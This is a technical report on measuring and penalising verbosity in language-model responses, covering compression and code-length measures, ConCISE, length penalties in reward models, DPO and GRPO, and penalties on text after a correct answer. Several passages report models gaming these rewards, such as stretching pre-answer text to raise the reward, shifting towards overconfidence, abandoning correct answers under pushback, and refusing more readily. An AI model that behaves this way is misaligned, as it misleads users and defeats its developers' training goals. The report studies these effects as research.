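Pieces from the middle and end of a response are at a disadvantage when judged alone because they lack context. A sentence that begins "It also works at a lower temperature" is hard to judge if the evaluator can't see what "it" is. Deleting one stretch at a time, of the same length at each position, and keeping the rest would reduce this problem. Deleting the same amount of text at random would show how much of the loss comes simply from damaging the text.

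The most informative pairs of responses would share an opening and differ only later. A researcher could have a model continue the same first 100 tokens in two ways, then ask people to compare the full responses. An evaluator that reads only the shared opening would have to guess which response people preferred. If people rarely had a clear preference, the later text would matter little for that kind of prompt.

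Researchers can also introduce a difference deliberately. In the chicken response, they could leave the first 80 tokens unchanged and shorten the time given for holding the meat at a lower temperature, so that it is too short to make the meat safe. The change wouldn't affect someone who only needs "74 °C", but someone who cooks the bird slowly could become ill.

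## Can compression measure how much a text says?

The tests so far need a person or a model to judge the text, which compression seems to avoid. If a program can store a response in very little space, the response must be repetitive or predictable, and a recap should take up less space than the information it repeats. This works for some kinds of repetition but fails for others, because useful text can be predictable and nonsense is usually hard to predict.

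### Repeated strings

gzip, a common compression program, knows nothing about language. It works through a text and replaces any string that appeared earlier with a short instruction, such as "go back 412 characters and copy 60". It then gives common characters shorter codes than rare ones. This is lossless compression, which means that reversing the steps gives back exactly the original text. The usual measure is:

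ratio = compressed size / original size

A text with a ratio of 0.4 shrinks to 40% of its size, and a lower ratio means more repetition.

Some papers invert the ratio. *CurLL* (2025), a test of how language models learn new skills in sequence, divides the original size by the compressed size, so a higher number means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes the ratio as compressed over original in its introduction, but its formula divides original by compressed, and its results, mostly between 2.3 and 2.7, follow the formula. A value of 2.5 in that paper equals a ratio of 0.4 in this report.

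A compression ratio also depends on how the original text's size is measured. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026), gzip's average ratio for the same ten groups of chatbot conversations is 0.44 in one table and 0.77 in another. The lower figure comes from measuring the original in bytes, and the higher one from counting about 15 bits for each token. A token takes up more than 15 bits as ordinary text, so the second method divides the compressed size by a smaller number.

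Overhead also raises the ratio for short texts. gzip adds an 18-byte header and trailer to every file, and the five-byte answer "Paris" becomes 25 bytes, a ratio of 5. A short text also has little earlier text for gzip to copy from, which raises the ratio further.

### Surprise to a language model

The probabilities a language model gives to a text's tokens can also measure the text:

code length = sum of −log₂ p(token given the prompt and the prefix)

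A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit to encode, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10. Arithmetic coding can use these probabilities to compress a text to almost exactly the sum of its tokens' bits.

Code length depends on the model as well as the text. Mistral-7B compressed Rinberg and colleagues' conversations to a ratio of 0.18. After extra training on similar conversations, it compressed the same text to 0.09, half the earlier length.

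Code length measures how hard a text is for one model to predict, which may be very different from how much the text tells a reader. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to "74" as the temperature in °C that chicken has to reach. The "74" in the core answer then adds only about 0.15 bits, even though the cook asked because they had no idea. Code length also depends on whether the model is given the prompt. Repeating the user's question adds very few bits if it is, but as many as any other text if it isn't.

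Predictable text isn't always useless, either. In *Shorthand for Thought*, Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026) measured the uncertainty at each token in 10,000 reasoning traces from the model QwQ-32B. About 15% of the tokens belonged to stock phrases such as "Let me reconsider". Once a phrase had begun, uncertainty about its remaining tokens was mostly 33% to 79% below the average for other tokens, and the longest phrases showed the biggest drop. But many of these phrases introduce a check or a change of approach, and correct traces contained more signs of checking and recovery than incorrect ones.

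### How much a reader would lose

A third kind of measure asks how far someone can shorten a text before it loses information. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, have a language model do the shortening. It receives a question and an answer, and writes three shorter versions of the answer: a summary in new words, an extract made of the most relevant sentences, and a pruned copy without the words it considers unnecessary. A second prompt then asks whether each version keeps the meaning and every named entity, such as a date or place. The score is:

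ConCISE = ⅓ × [(1 − (|A| − |AS|) / |A|) + (1 − (|A| − |ES|) / |A|) + (1 − (|A| − |RW|) / |A|)]

|A| is the number of words in the answer, and the other three are the word counts of the summary, the extract and the pruned copy. Each term simplifies to the share of words that survives, such as |AS| / |A|. If a 200-word answer is reduced to a 40-word summary, a 60-word extract and an 80-word pruned copy, the score is the average of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which is 0.3. A score near 1 means almost nothing could be cut.

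However, the paper defines |AS| as the difference in length between the answer and its summary, and does the same for the other two. Each term would then be the share of words removed, so the example would score 0.7 and a high score would mean a wordy answer. The first reading is probably right, since the scores rose with human ratings of conciseness.

Ghafari and colleagues tested the metric on answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages, along with versions that GPT-4o had padded with filler and repetition. Three people rated the answers from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs. The metric's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.63 when GPT-4o did the shortening and between 0.47 and 0.54 when three other models did. The metric matched the raters' preferences in 90% to 94% of the pairwise comparisons.

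That agreement is not very impressive, because the prompt for the padded versions asked for "notably longer" text. A word count might have done just as well, but the researchers don't report one. The only alternative they tried was asking a GPT model directly. It picked the more concise answer 39% of the time, which is worse than chance. That is odd for such an easy task and may point to a problem with the setup.

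The metric also compares the shortened versions only with the original answer, so it doesn't measure whether that answer did what the user asked. "It is very large", a vague reply that Zhang and colleagues classed as verbosity compensation, has almost nothing to cut and would score close to 1. An irrelevant fact about a named person would count as meaning to preserve. Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, also warn that a required regulatory disclosure can look like padding.

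Shorter text may also be harder to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles with the same facts. The rewrites were 2.7% shorter on average, but a model trained on eye-tracking data predicted that people would spend 1.6% longer on each word, so total reading time fell by only 1.2%. Predicted time per word tended to rise more in rewrites that cut more. These results are only a hint, because the differences are small and the model's predictions were typically off by about 8%.

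### What each passage adds

gzip and code length can both show where in a response the new material is. For gzip, a researcher compresses the text up to the end of a passage, compresses the text before it, and subtracts:

bits added = compressed size with the passage − compressed size without it

With a language model, the bits added are simply the code lengths of the passage's own tokens, added up.

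Suppose a response contains 800 characters of advice on cooking chicken, which gzip compresses at a ratio of 0.55. The response then has one of four 200-character endings. The numbers are made up, but the figure for new advice under the language model assumes 2.7 bits per token, based on Mistral-7B's ratio of 0.18.

| Ending | Bits added, gzip | gzip ratio of the whole | Bits added, language model |
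|---|---|---|---|
| Recap, word for word | 24 | 0.44 | 15 |
| Recap, paraphrased | 750 | 0.53 | 60 |
| New advice | 850 | 0.55 | 135 |
| Random letters | 1,040 | 0.57 | 950 |

gzip can store the word-for-word recap as a single copy instruction. The paraphrase defeats it. If the advice is "cook it to 74 °C in the thickest part" and the recap is "the centre must reach 74 °C", the two share "74 °C" and a few scraps such as "the", so gzip treats the recap almost like new advice. The language model has the earlier advice in its prefix and finds the paraphrase much easier to predict.

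Both methods give the most bits to the random letters. No compressor can store 200 random letters in much less than 940 bits on average, because they have no pattern to exploit.

The number of bits each passage adds is more informative than the compression ratio of the whole text so far. The word-for-word recap adds practically nothing, but the overall ratio falls only from 0.55 to 0.44 because it still includes the first 800 characters. Gzip can also copy only from roughly the last 32,000 characters, so if the final summary of a very long report repeated the opening, gzip would compress it as if it were new text.

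Dividing compressed size by length can also reverse which of two texts scores higher. Rinberg and colleagues asked Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, to solve competition mathematics problems and then rewrite its solutions as succinctly as possible. A typical solution went from 2,100 characters to 590. The rewrites lost stock phrases such as "Therefore", so each remaining character took nearly twice as many bits to encode, but the total number of bits still fell by about half.

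### Do models write more repetitively than people?

Two studies used gzip to compare model and human text and got opposite results. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, found model text more compressible in two of their three comparisons. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found it less compressible, with an average compression ratio of 0.587 against 0.541 for human text.

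| Study | What the models wrote | Length | More compressible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Continuations of human texts, by GPT-4o and Llama models | 466–489 words | Model text |
| Hadad and colleagues | Grokipedia entries, mostly rewritten from Wikipedia | Up to about 500 sentences | Model text, most clearly from about 50 sentences |
| Hadad and colleagues | Posts by AI agents on Moltbook, compared with Reddit | Short posts | Human text, slightly |
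| Creanga and Dinu | Articles, posts and abstracts, mostly by an older model, Bloomz | Not matched | Human text |

Length probably explains part of the conflict. In the first comparison, the ratio for model text kept falling after about 20 sentences, while the ratio for human text levelled off. A habit of reusing phrases is more likely to show up in a longer text. Hadad and colleagues, who studied short posts on Moltbook, found a difference in the same direction as Creanga and Dinu did. They suggest that prompts for casual conversation may also have made the agents' writing less regular.

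Creanga and Dinu didn't match the lengths of their 200 samples. Elsewhere in their paper, the Bloomz texts average about 50 verbs and the human ones 62, which suggests that the model's texts were shorter. Shorter texts have higher ratios. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* reports a ratio of 0.38 for full news articles, which averaged 452 words, and 0.42 for just their first three sentences. Journalists wrote both, and the difference is almost as big as the one Creanga and Dinu found between models and people. This is only a rough guide to the effect of length, because the articles were joined together before compression.

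Vocabulary may explain more of why gzip compresses model-written texts less. Creanga and Dinu also measured how well GPT-2, a language model from 2019, predicted the same texts. The model-written ones were easier to predict, with a perplexity of 30 against 40, even though they were harder to compress. They suggest that models choose words that fit the context but draw on a wider vocabulary, which leaves gzip fewer repeated strings to copy. Cekini and colleagues found the same combination in a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Its rewrites had 32% more lexical diversity than the original articles, and their words were 6.5% less surprising on average, as measured with a small language model. They didn't run gzip, so this supports the explanation without testing it.

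A wide vocabulary doesn't always make text harder to compress, though. Grokipedia's entries had more varied words than Wikipedia's and still compressed better, as did GPT-4o's continuations. Over a few hundred words or more, repeated sentence patterns may outweigh the variety of words. Cutting the texts from both studies to the same lengths and compressing them again could test this.

In Rinberg and colleagues' tests, the ordinary version of Mistral compressed chatbot conversations about as much as Wikipedia, to 0.18 and 0.17 compared with 0.176. The conversations appear about twice as compressible only when their figures from versions with extra training, 0.09 and 0.10, are compared with Wikipedia's figure from the ordinary version. With extra training for both, Wikipedia comes to 0.148 and the conversations do compress better, but that probably reflects how much the training helped more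 than it reflects the original text.

None of these studies shows that models pad their writing. Hadad and colleagues say their measure captures regularity, not meaning or truth.

### Checking compression against known copies

Compression is a more convincing measure when researchers already know which text is redundant. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?*, studied the output of a system that had extracted information from 167,034 patient records. They traced each of the output's 2.5 billion tokens to a source. They found that 10.9% were unique content and 79.4% were redundant, mostly because the system attached a copy of the patient's story to every fact it extracted. The rest were identifiers and similar data.

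gzip reached much the same conclusion without any of this information. It shrank the whole collection to a ratio of 0.059 and the unique part to only 0.225. Three other compressors also found a large gap.

A second check is less persuasive. Lazem and Teahan report that the copied text makes up 74.8% of the compressed collection, and they treat this as agreeing with its 67.5% share of the tokens. But text that compresses this well should make up a much smaller share of the compressed file than of the original, around 40% by their own gzip ratios. The 74.8% looks more like the copied text's share before compression.

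The two methods give different results for the patient summaries. The system wrote one summary per patient and copied nothing into it, so the summaries had essentially no redundancy when measured by source. Compression still shrank them by 81%, because clinical summaries tend to use similar phrasing. If one patient's summary disappeared, a doctor who needed it would lose all its information, however much it resembled the others.

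The copies did make the text less useful for training. Lazem and Teahan trained two versions of a medical language model, one on text from the full collection and one on an equal amount from the unique part, then had both find disease names in other documents. On one test, the version trained on unique text scored 0.701 and the other scored 0.672, where 1 is perfect. On a second test, the version trained on unique text scored 0.014 higher.

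### Bits and usefulness

Code length can be greater for a false statement than for a true one. If a model gives the right temperature, "74", a probability of 90% and the wrong one, "47", a probability of 1 in 1,000, the wrong one takes about 10 bits to encode and the right one 0.15. By this measure, the dangerous answer contains far more information. Hu and colleagues' information mass has the same weakness because it also depends on predictability. gzip barely distinguishes the two numbers.

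A few bits can also be more useful than a page of text, depending on what the recipient has got wrong. Rinberg and colleagues had Haiku solve a problem, ask a stronger model, Claude Opus, ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revise it. On one school mathematics problem, Haiku asked whether it had correctly understood the phrase "10 times more than the fourth friend". The answer was no, and that one bit identified the mistake. Ten bits won't usually replace a full response, though, because Opus had the correct solution and much of the benefit on easier problems came from Haiku rechecking its own work.

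Gzip is a good choice for finding copied text if the texts are about the same length and long enough for gzip's overhead not to matter. Code length by passage is better for finding the point where a response stops adding anything, because it can detect a paraphrased recap. The researcher should give the scoring model the prompt and check how much of the content it can already predict without the response. Neither method measures how much an editor can cut, which requires a shortened version and a test of what the reader lost. Rinberg and colleagues describe one such test, in which one model writes questions about the original and another tries to answer them from the shorter version.

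### Compression as a training reward

gzip's ratio would make a poor reward. Training a model towards a low ratio would encourage word-for-word recaps, like the one that brought the chicken response down from 0.55 to 0.44. Training it towards a high ratio would encourage odd words and, in the extreme, random letters.

Code length has done better, at least on problems with a checkable answer. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, trained small models to reason with this reward:

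reward = 1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0, minus β × code length of the trace

β sets how much the code length counts. A separate base model, which stays fixed and doesn't see the prompt, supplies the probabilities. If it gave every token the same probability, each would cost the same and the formula would be an ordinary length penalty. With a low β, a model called DeepScaleR-1.5B gained 1.5 percentage points across five sets of mathematics problems, and its traces became about 24% shorter.

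Massoli and colleagues argue that this penalty removes redundancy because redundant tokens add to it without making the answer more likely to be right. That's true, but predictable tokens add very little. In the chicken example, the penalty for the new advice is nine times the penalty for the word-for-word recap, although the two are equally long. In mathematics, rewarding correct answers preserves the surprising steps that matter. An ordinary response has no comparable reward for keeping the advice on slow cooking, so the same penalty could remove that advice first and leave the recap.

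Mild pressure towards predictable text doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Rinberg and colleagues had Opus attempt 90 competition problems up to ten times each, and picking the most compressible attempt gave an accuracy within a few percentage points of picking at random. In one setup with Haiku, picking the most compressible attempt raised accuracy from 30% to 38%. But choosing among finished answers puts much less pressure on the text than training does, and the researchers didn't measure whether the chosen answers were clear or complete.

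Meaning-preserving shortening comes closest to what a developer wants to reward, because it measures how much of a text can be removed without losing meaning. But ConCISE isn't ready to be used as a reward, since a model trained on it alone could score well with a dense list of irrelevant facts, or with "It is very large". The developer would at least need to check that the response does what the user asked, and judge the shortened versions by whether they still do it rather than by whether they match the original.

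## What do length penalties remove when they count every token alike?

Developers who want shorter responses usually penalise the number of tokens, whatever the tokens say. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each one:

reward = r − α × length

Here r is the reward model's score and α is the price of a token. Suppose α is 0.01, and the score of the 300-token chicken response is the sum of separate credits for its four parts:

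| Part | Tokens | Learned reward | Penalty | Net | Learned reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesies | 20 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.015 |
| Core answer | 60 | 2.4 | 0.6 | +1.8 | 0.040 |
| Supporting detail | 120 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0075 |
| Recap | 100 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.004 |

Training will favour a response without the detail and the recap, since each costs more than it earns. The courtesies stay, although the detail earns three times as much, because they are so short. A part survives if its learned reward per token is higher than α. Raising α therefore removes more text, but always in the same order:

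| Price per token | What remains |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | Everything |
| 0.005 | Courtesies, core answer, detail |
| 0.01 | Courtesies, core answer |
| 0.02 | Core answer |

No uniform penalty removes the courtesies and keeps the detail. If the reward model gave the detail 0.4 instead of 0.9, a rising penalty would remove it before even the recap. The penalty removes text with a low learned reward per token, whether or not that text is useful.

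Real reward models don't add up separate credits, and training rarely removes a part completely, because it also penalises drifting from the starting model. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the ideal result of balancing all three:

P_trained(response) ∝ P_start(response) × exp((r − α × length) / β)

β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. Suppose it is 0.1, and the starting model includes each optional part half of the time. At a price of 0.01, the trained model would include the courtesies 73% of the time, the detail 5% and the recap less than 1%.

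### Splitting length from quality

A fixed price was an early remedy, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, compared it with a different one. They gave a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trained their sum to predict human preferences. An extra term in the training loss pushes the two apart:

length loss = |correlation(quality score, length)| − correlation(length score, length)

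The loss is lowest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length exactly. Another term in the loss keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score alone.

On a set of human-rated conversations, the rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but accuracy at predicting human choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. This small overall drop combines a fall from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people chose the longer response with a rise from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they chose the shorter one. The quality score was still wrong on most pairs where people chose the shorter response. Those pairs may be harder, or some preference for length may have survived because the loss measures correlation across a batch of different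 prompts, while raters compare responses to the same prompt.

Like AlpacaEval's length correction, ODIN can also remove credit for useful detail that makes responses longer.

GPT-4 and eight students preferred responses from the model trained with ODIN to those from the model trained with a fixed penalty per token, when both models' responses had about the same average length. However, Chen and colleagues tried fewer settings for the fixed penalty. As with AdapAlpaca, matching the lengths doesn't show whether either model's responses were the right length.

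### Length terms in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues put the length penalty into its loss:

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred − gain of rejected) + α × (length of preferred − length of rejected))

A response's gain is the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model. At the start of training, both responses in a pair have a gain of zero, so without a length term each pair's training update has a weight of 0.5. With a length term and α set to 0.01, the weight falls to 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. A pair loses the same weight whether people preferred the longer response for a needed safety warning or for a recap of the same length.

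The length term counteracts DPO's strong tendency to lengthen responses. In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, preferred responses were only 5% longer than rejected ones, but ordinary DPO produced responses about twice as long. When GPT-4 judged the responses, models trained with the length term could win up to 20% more often than more cautious DPO models with responses of the same length.

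The more cautious models in those comparisons also had a higher β, so both β and the length term changed. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined the results at a fixed β of 0.05. They put the win rate on summaries of Reddit posts at about 56% without the length term and 44% to 45% with it. Park and colleagues describe the drop as not statistically significant, but with 256 responses per setting, an 11-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4's bias toward longer text could explain part of the drop.

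*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the likelihood of a long response enters the loss. It reports 10% to 40% shorter responses and better performance.

SimPO, another DPO variant from 2024, divides by length:

reward = (β / length) × log P(response)

Dividing a response's total log probability by its token count makes the reward a per-token average, so length alone no longer makes it larger in magnitude. But padding can raise the average. Suppose a core answer's 60 tokens have an average log probability of −0.5, and a 100-token recap, which is easy to predict, averages −0.1. Adding the recap lowers the total from −30 to −40 but raises the average from −0.5 to −0.25. The model then has to learn from the preference pairs that the recap makes the response worse.

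Dividing a reward model's score by length would have the opposite problem. In the chicken response, the core answer alone scores 0.04 per token, and adding any other part lowers that average, so this method would remove the detail even for a reader who needs it.

### A penalty only beyond a limit

A developer can also penalise only the length that exceeds a limit. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) used this method for models that write research plans. An AI judge scored each plan against a list of requirements, and early in the work the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is likely to meet more requirements by chance, and AI judges tend to favour length. The researchers then set no limit on the length of the model's reasoning but penalised any final plan that exceeded a strict limit.

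Under a token limit, including one part of a response can mean leaving out another. With 180 tokens available, the best-scoring version of the chicken response has the core answer and the detail, without the courtesies or the recap. The slow cook needs that version, and no per-token penalty produces it. With only 100 tokens available, the detail no longer fits, and the best-scoring version includes the courtesies instead. The limit therefore has to suit the task. A tight limit can lower scores, as it did for the military planning briefs described earlier, where most models scored higher without the 3,000-word limit.

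### Shorter and less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what happens as a length penalty gets stronger. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on general prompts using GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. A recent Skywork reward model scored the responses, and the researchers subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score per 100 tokens. They trained four models at each setting.

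They penalised only one bias, length, and then looked for changes in factual accuracy, stated confidence and sycophancy (here, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects).

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-question accuracy (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
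| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The strongest penalty made responses 17% shorter and lowered accuracy on open questions by 15 percentage points. Training without a penalty didn't change accuracy, so the penalty caused the drop. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

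Missing detail probably doesn't explain the lost accuracy. In the TriviaQA test, the model gives an answer and the probability that it is right, so there is little detail to lose. The penalty seems to have changed the model's behaviour more generally. The researchers didn't count how often the model refused to answer, and refusals could account for some of the wrong answers.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training stops rewarding length, the model shifts towards another feature that the reward model scores highly. They think that feature was confidence in this case. Reward models tend to give higher scores to confident wording, and a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" also uses tokens, so a length penalty discourages it further.

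The evidence for the loss of accuracy is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. The researchers didn't test whether the trained models were earning more reward through confidence, and the penalty may simply have been strong enough to damage the model. The damage also varied a lot between runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for accuracy under the strongest penalty. The loss under the weaker penalty could be due to chance.

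Other experiments that Lamparth and colleagues collect point to different side effects. When Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models with a fixed penalty per token, quality still declined late in training, and the models became too ready to refuse requests. Wu and colleagues (2023) used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the responses and lowered their factuality and completeness scores. This is the most direct evidence here on completeness, but the scores came from the same reward models that guided the training.

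### Why a standard test can miss the damage

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

Their proof uses a reward that adds up three features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Each has a variance of 1 and follows a bell curve in the starting model's responses. Removing length from the reward changes the average of either of the others by:

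change = −(covariance with length) / β

When β is 1 and the covariance between quality and length is 0.5, the starting model's longer responses tend to be better, and removing length from the reward lowers average quality by 0.5. If the covariance is −0.5, removing length raises average quality by 0.5. The covariance between confidence and length likewise determines whether confidence changes. A fixed test set can't show these changes, because its responses are the same whichever model the developer trains. To measure them, the developer has to use the corrected reward to train a model or select a model's responses, then evaluate the resulting responses.

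*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length by fitting a curve to reward against length and subtracting it from the scores. This raised the average RewardBench result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. Lamparth and colleagues applied this correction to five reward models and had each pick the best of 64 responses to every prompt.

On AlpacaEval questions, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts pooled together. Among responses to the same prompt, the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Only the same-prompt correlation matters for picking a response, because the reward model only compares responses to the same prompt. On school mathematics, the accuracy of the chosen responses fell from 62.1% to 61.2% on average, and from 71.5% to 67.9% for the AllenAI reward model.

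Fein and colleagues' correction to internal activations did better on mathematics, at 62.8%, but all of its average gain came from the oldest reward model, DeBERTa. Fein and Lamparth worked on both that method and this comparison, and they used the rival method untuned, at its default strength.

Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases, most of which target length. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the new tests. For another twelve, the papers reported better responses after training or selection but didn't check enough side effects to rule out a substitution. For the other 13, the papers didn't isolate the method's effect on response quality.

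### Can the penalty adapt to the task?

An obvious reply is that these penalties cut substance because they are the same for every prompt, and a better one would allow more words where the task needs them. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this directly. Their reward model has separate quality and length scores, as ODIN does, but keeps both:

reward = quality score + p(prompt) × length score

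The model learns p, the weight on length, from the prompt. Bu and colleagues compared this approach with ODIN and with balancing the training data by length. They split WebGPT answer pairs by whether people chose the longer or shorter answer. They then trained a language model with each reward model and used GPT-4o to compare its responses with those of a model trained without correction.

| Reward model | Errors, longer answer preferred | Errors, shorter answer preferred | Average response after training | Wins and losses against uncorrected |
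|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 19% | 64% | 261 tokens | – |
| Balanced data | 44% | 37% | 125 tokens | 25% and 45% |
| ODIN | 45% | 39% | 206 tokens | 28% and 31% |
| Adaptive weight | 30% | 47% | 228 tokens | 37% and 28% |

The uniform corrections more than doubled the error rate where people preferred the longer answer. The adaptive weight avoided more than half of that increase and was the only correction to win more comparisons than it lost. Its responses were shorter than the uncorrected ones, so a judge's preference for length can't explain the result. ODIN does worse here than in its own paper, perhaps because Bu and colleagues compared models at the same point in training instead of at the same response length.

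An error on a pair where people chose the longer answer doesn't always mean the reward model ignored useful content. Raters have a length bias too, and some probably chose the longer answer because of its length. The adaptive weight may have learned part of that bias along with the real need for detail.

Much of the newer work adapts by comparing a response with the model's other attempts at the same prompt. NVIDIA's report on its own model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes this:

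adjusted reward = base reward + λ_think × trace bonus + λ_answer × response bonus

Each bonus is positive for an attempt that is short for its prompt and negative for a long one, and the bonuses average zero across the group, so a hard problem doesn't lose reward for needing a long trace. The separate weights let NVIDIA shorten the trace and the response by different amounts. The trace was the main problem because it grew quickly during training, even though the reward model was given only the final response. NVIDIA also gives an extra bonus for brevity, but only to high-quality responses.

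*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) also compares lengths within a group, but multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the subtracted penalty is 0.001 per token. A correct answer of 1,200 tokens then scores −0.2, while a wrong one of 100 tokens scores higher, at −0.1. Multiplying by a positive factor instead keeps the wrong answer at 0 and the correct one above 0. The researchers found that in RLHF, the method let responses grow moderately while that helped, then shortened them later in training. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (September 2026), a paper on open-ended tasks, takes its title from a similar idea.

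These methods can work well when a program can check the answer. *LACONIC* (2026) trained models under a length constraint, and they mostly kept the original models' accuracy on mathematics while using far fewer tokens. As with the code-length penalty, the reward for a correct answer protects the steps that lead to it. The content of an explanation or a piece of advice is protected only if the evaluator notices what is missing.

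In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain exam answers. They dropped the length penalty when they pooled subjects whose explanations differ in length, because a single coefficient was unstable across subjects. This is weak evidence against using a single coefficient, since the penalty took only 0.006 points off the score of a 300-word explanation, and two explanations' scores had to differ by at least 0.05 to form a training pair. They also say they worked out their rule for when to use the penalty after the experiments.

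Another option is to correct the reward model's training data. Kim, Oh and Lee do this in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* by generating pairs of responses designed to separate content quality from length. According to Lamparth and colleagues, training with these pairs raised a small model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 19% to 37% and shortened its responses. This approach could reduce the reward for a recap without reducing it for useful detail, which a uniform per-token penalty cannot do.

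Length penalties that compare attempts at the same prompt can also leave padding in place and discourage useful detail. If every attempt ends with a recap of similar length, none loses reward for it. When one attempt gives only the core answer and another adds the detail, the shorter one gets the larger bonus. A quality check prevents this only if the evaluator values the detail enough.

In the chicken example, adapting the penalty to each cook would solve most of the problem. A penalty of 0.02 per token leaves the hurried cook with just the core answer, and 0.005 leaves the slow cook with the core answer, the detail and 20 tokens of courtesies. But both cooks typed the same question, so a penalty that adapts to the prompt has to be the same for both. At 0.01, the slow cook loses the advice on holding time, and at 0.005, the hurried cook gets 120 tokens of detail they don't need. The hurried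 cook can still stop reading at token 80 because the temperature comes first, but the penalty per token doesn't depend on that order.

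## Can training penalise useless text according to where it falls?

Training can penalise text by its position if something marks where the useful part ends. In mathematics, the correct answer marks that point, and two methods have used it to shorten reasoning traces by 40% to 57% with little or no loss of accuracy. Ordinary responses have no such marker. Researchers have tried giving their later tokens less weight in training, but the late text often remains.

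### Penalising what follows the correct answer

Zhen and colleagues, who call the text after the first correct answer external redundancy, multiply three terms:

reward = correctness × repetition factor × (1 − external redundancy)

Correctness is 1 or 0, so a wrong final answer earns nothing however short the trace is. A 1,000-token trace that first writes the correct answer at token 600 keeps 60% of its reward. The repetition factor covers the text before that point and depends on s, the average similarity in meaning between neighbouring stretches:

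repetition factor = 1 − σ(20 × (s − 0.7))

At a similarity of 0.6 the trace keeps 88% of its reward, and at 0.8 it keeps 12%.

They trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models on mathematics problems with GRPO:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 84.1% → 84.9% | 82.2% → 83.8% | 28.5% → 34.0% | 4,595 → 2,698 |
| 7B | 91.1% → 90.9% | 91.2% → 89.8% | 52.3% → 53.2% | 3,640 → 2,181 |

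Most of the reduction in length seems to have come from the end of the trace. On AIME 2024, the 7B model's external redundancy fell from 31% to 4%, while the text before the answer shrank only from roughly 5,000 tokens to 4,800.

Zhen and colleagues also applied the two penalties in turn to DeepScaleR-1.5B. The tail penalty alone reduced external redundancy to 9% with almost no change in accuracy. When they added the repetition penalty, accuracy fell, most of all on AIME 2024. The repetition penalty always came second, so the extra training could account for some of the fall. Accuracy may also have fallen because some steps that look repetitive connect two parts of an argument.

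A model can raise its reward without shortening the tail, because the tail penalty depends on the tail's share of the trace. If the model stretches the 600 tokens before the answer to 1,600 and keeps the 400-token tail, the trace doubles in length and its reward rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In training with the tail penalty alone, traces got shorter at first and then longer again, which the researchers attribute to the model expanding the earlier text. Adding the repetition penalty stopped the later lengthening.

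### Counting the tail in tokens

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, avoid the loophole by charging for the tail's length in tokens:

reward = correctness × (1 − β × tokens after the anchor)

The anchor is the first sentence in the trace that contains the model's own final answer, even if that answer is wrong, because models also repeat themselves after a wrong answer. However, the penalty applies only when the final answer is correct, and in those traces the anchor should coincide with the first correct answer. With β at 0.0002, a 400-token tail reduces the reward by 8%, whether 600 or 1,600 tokens come before it.

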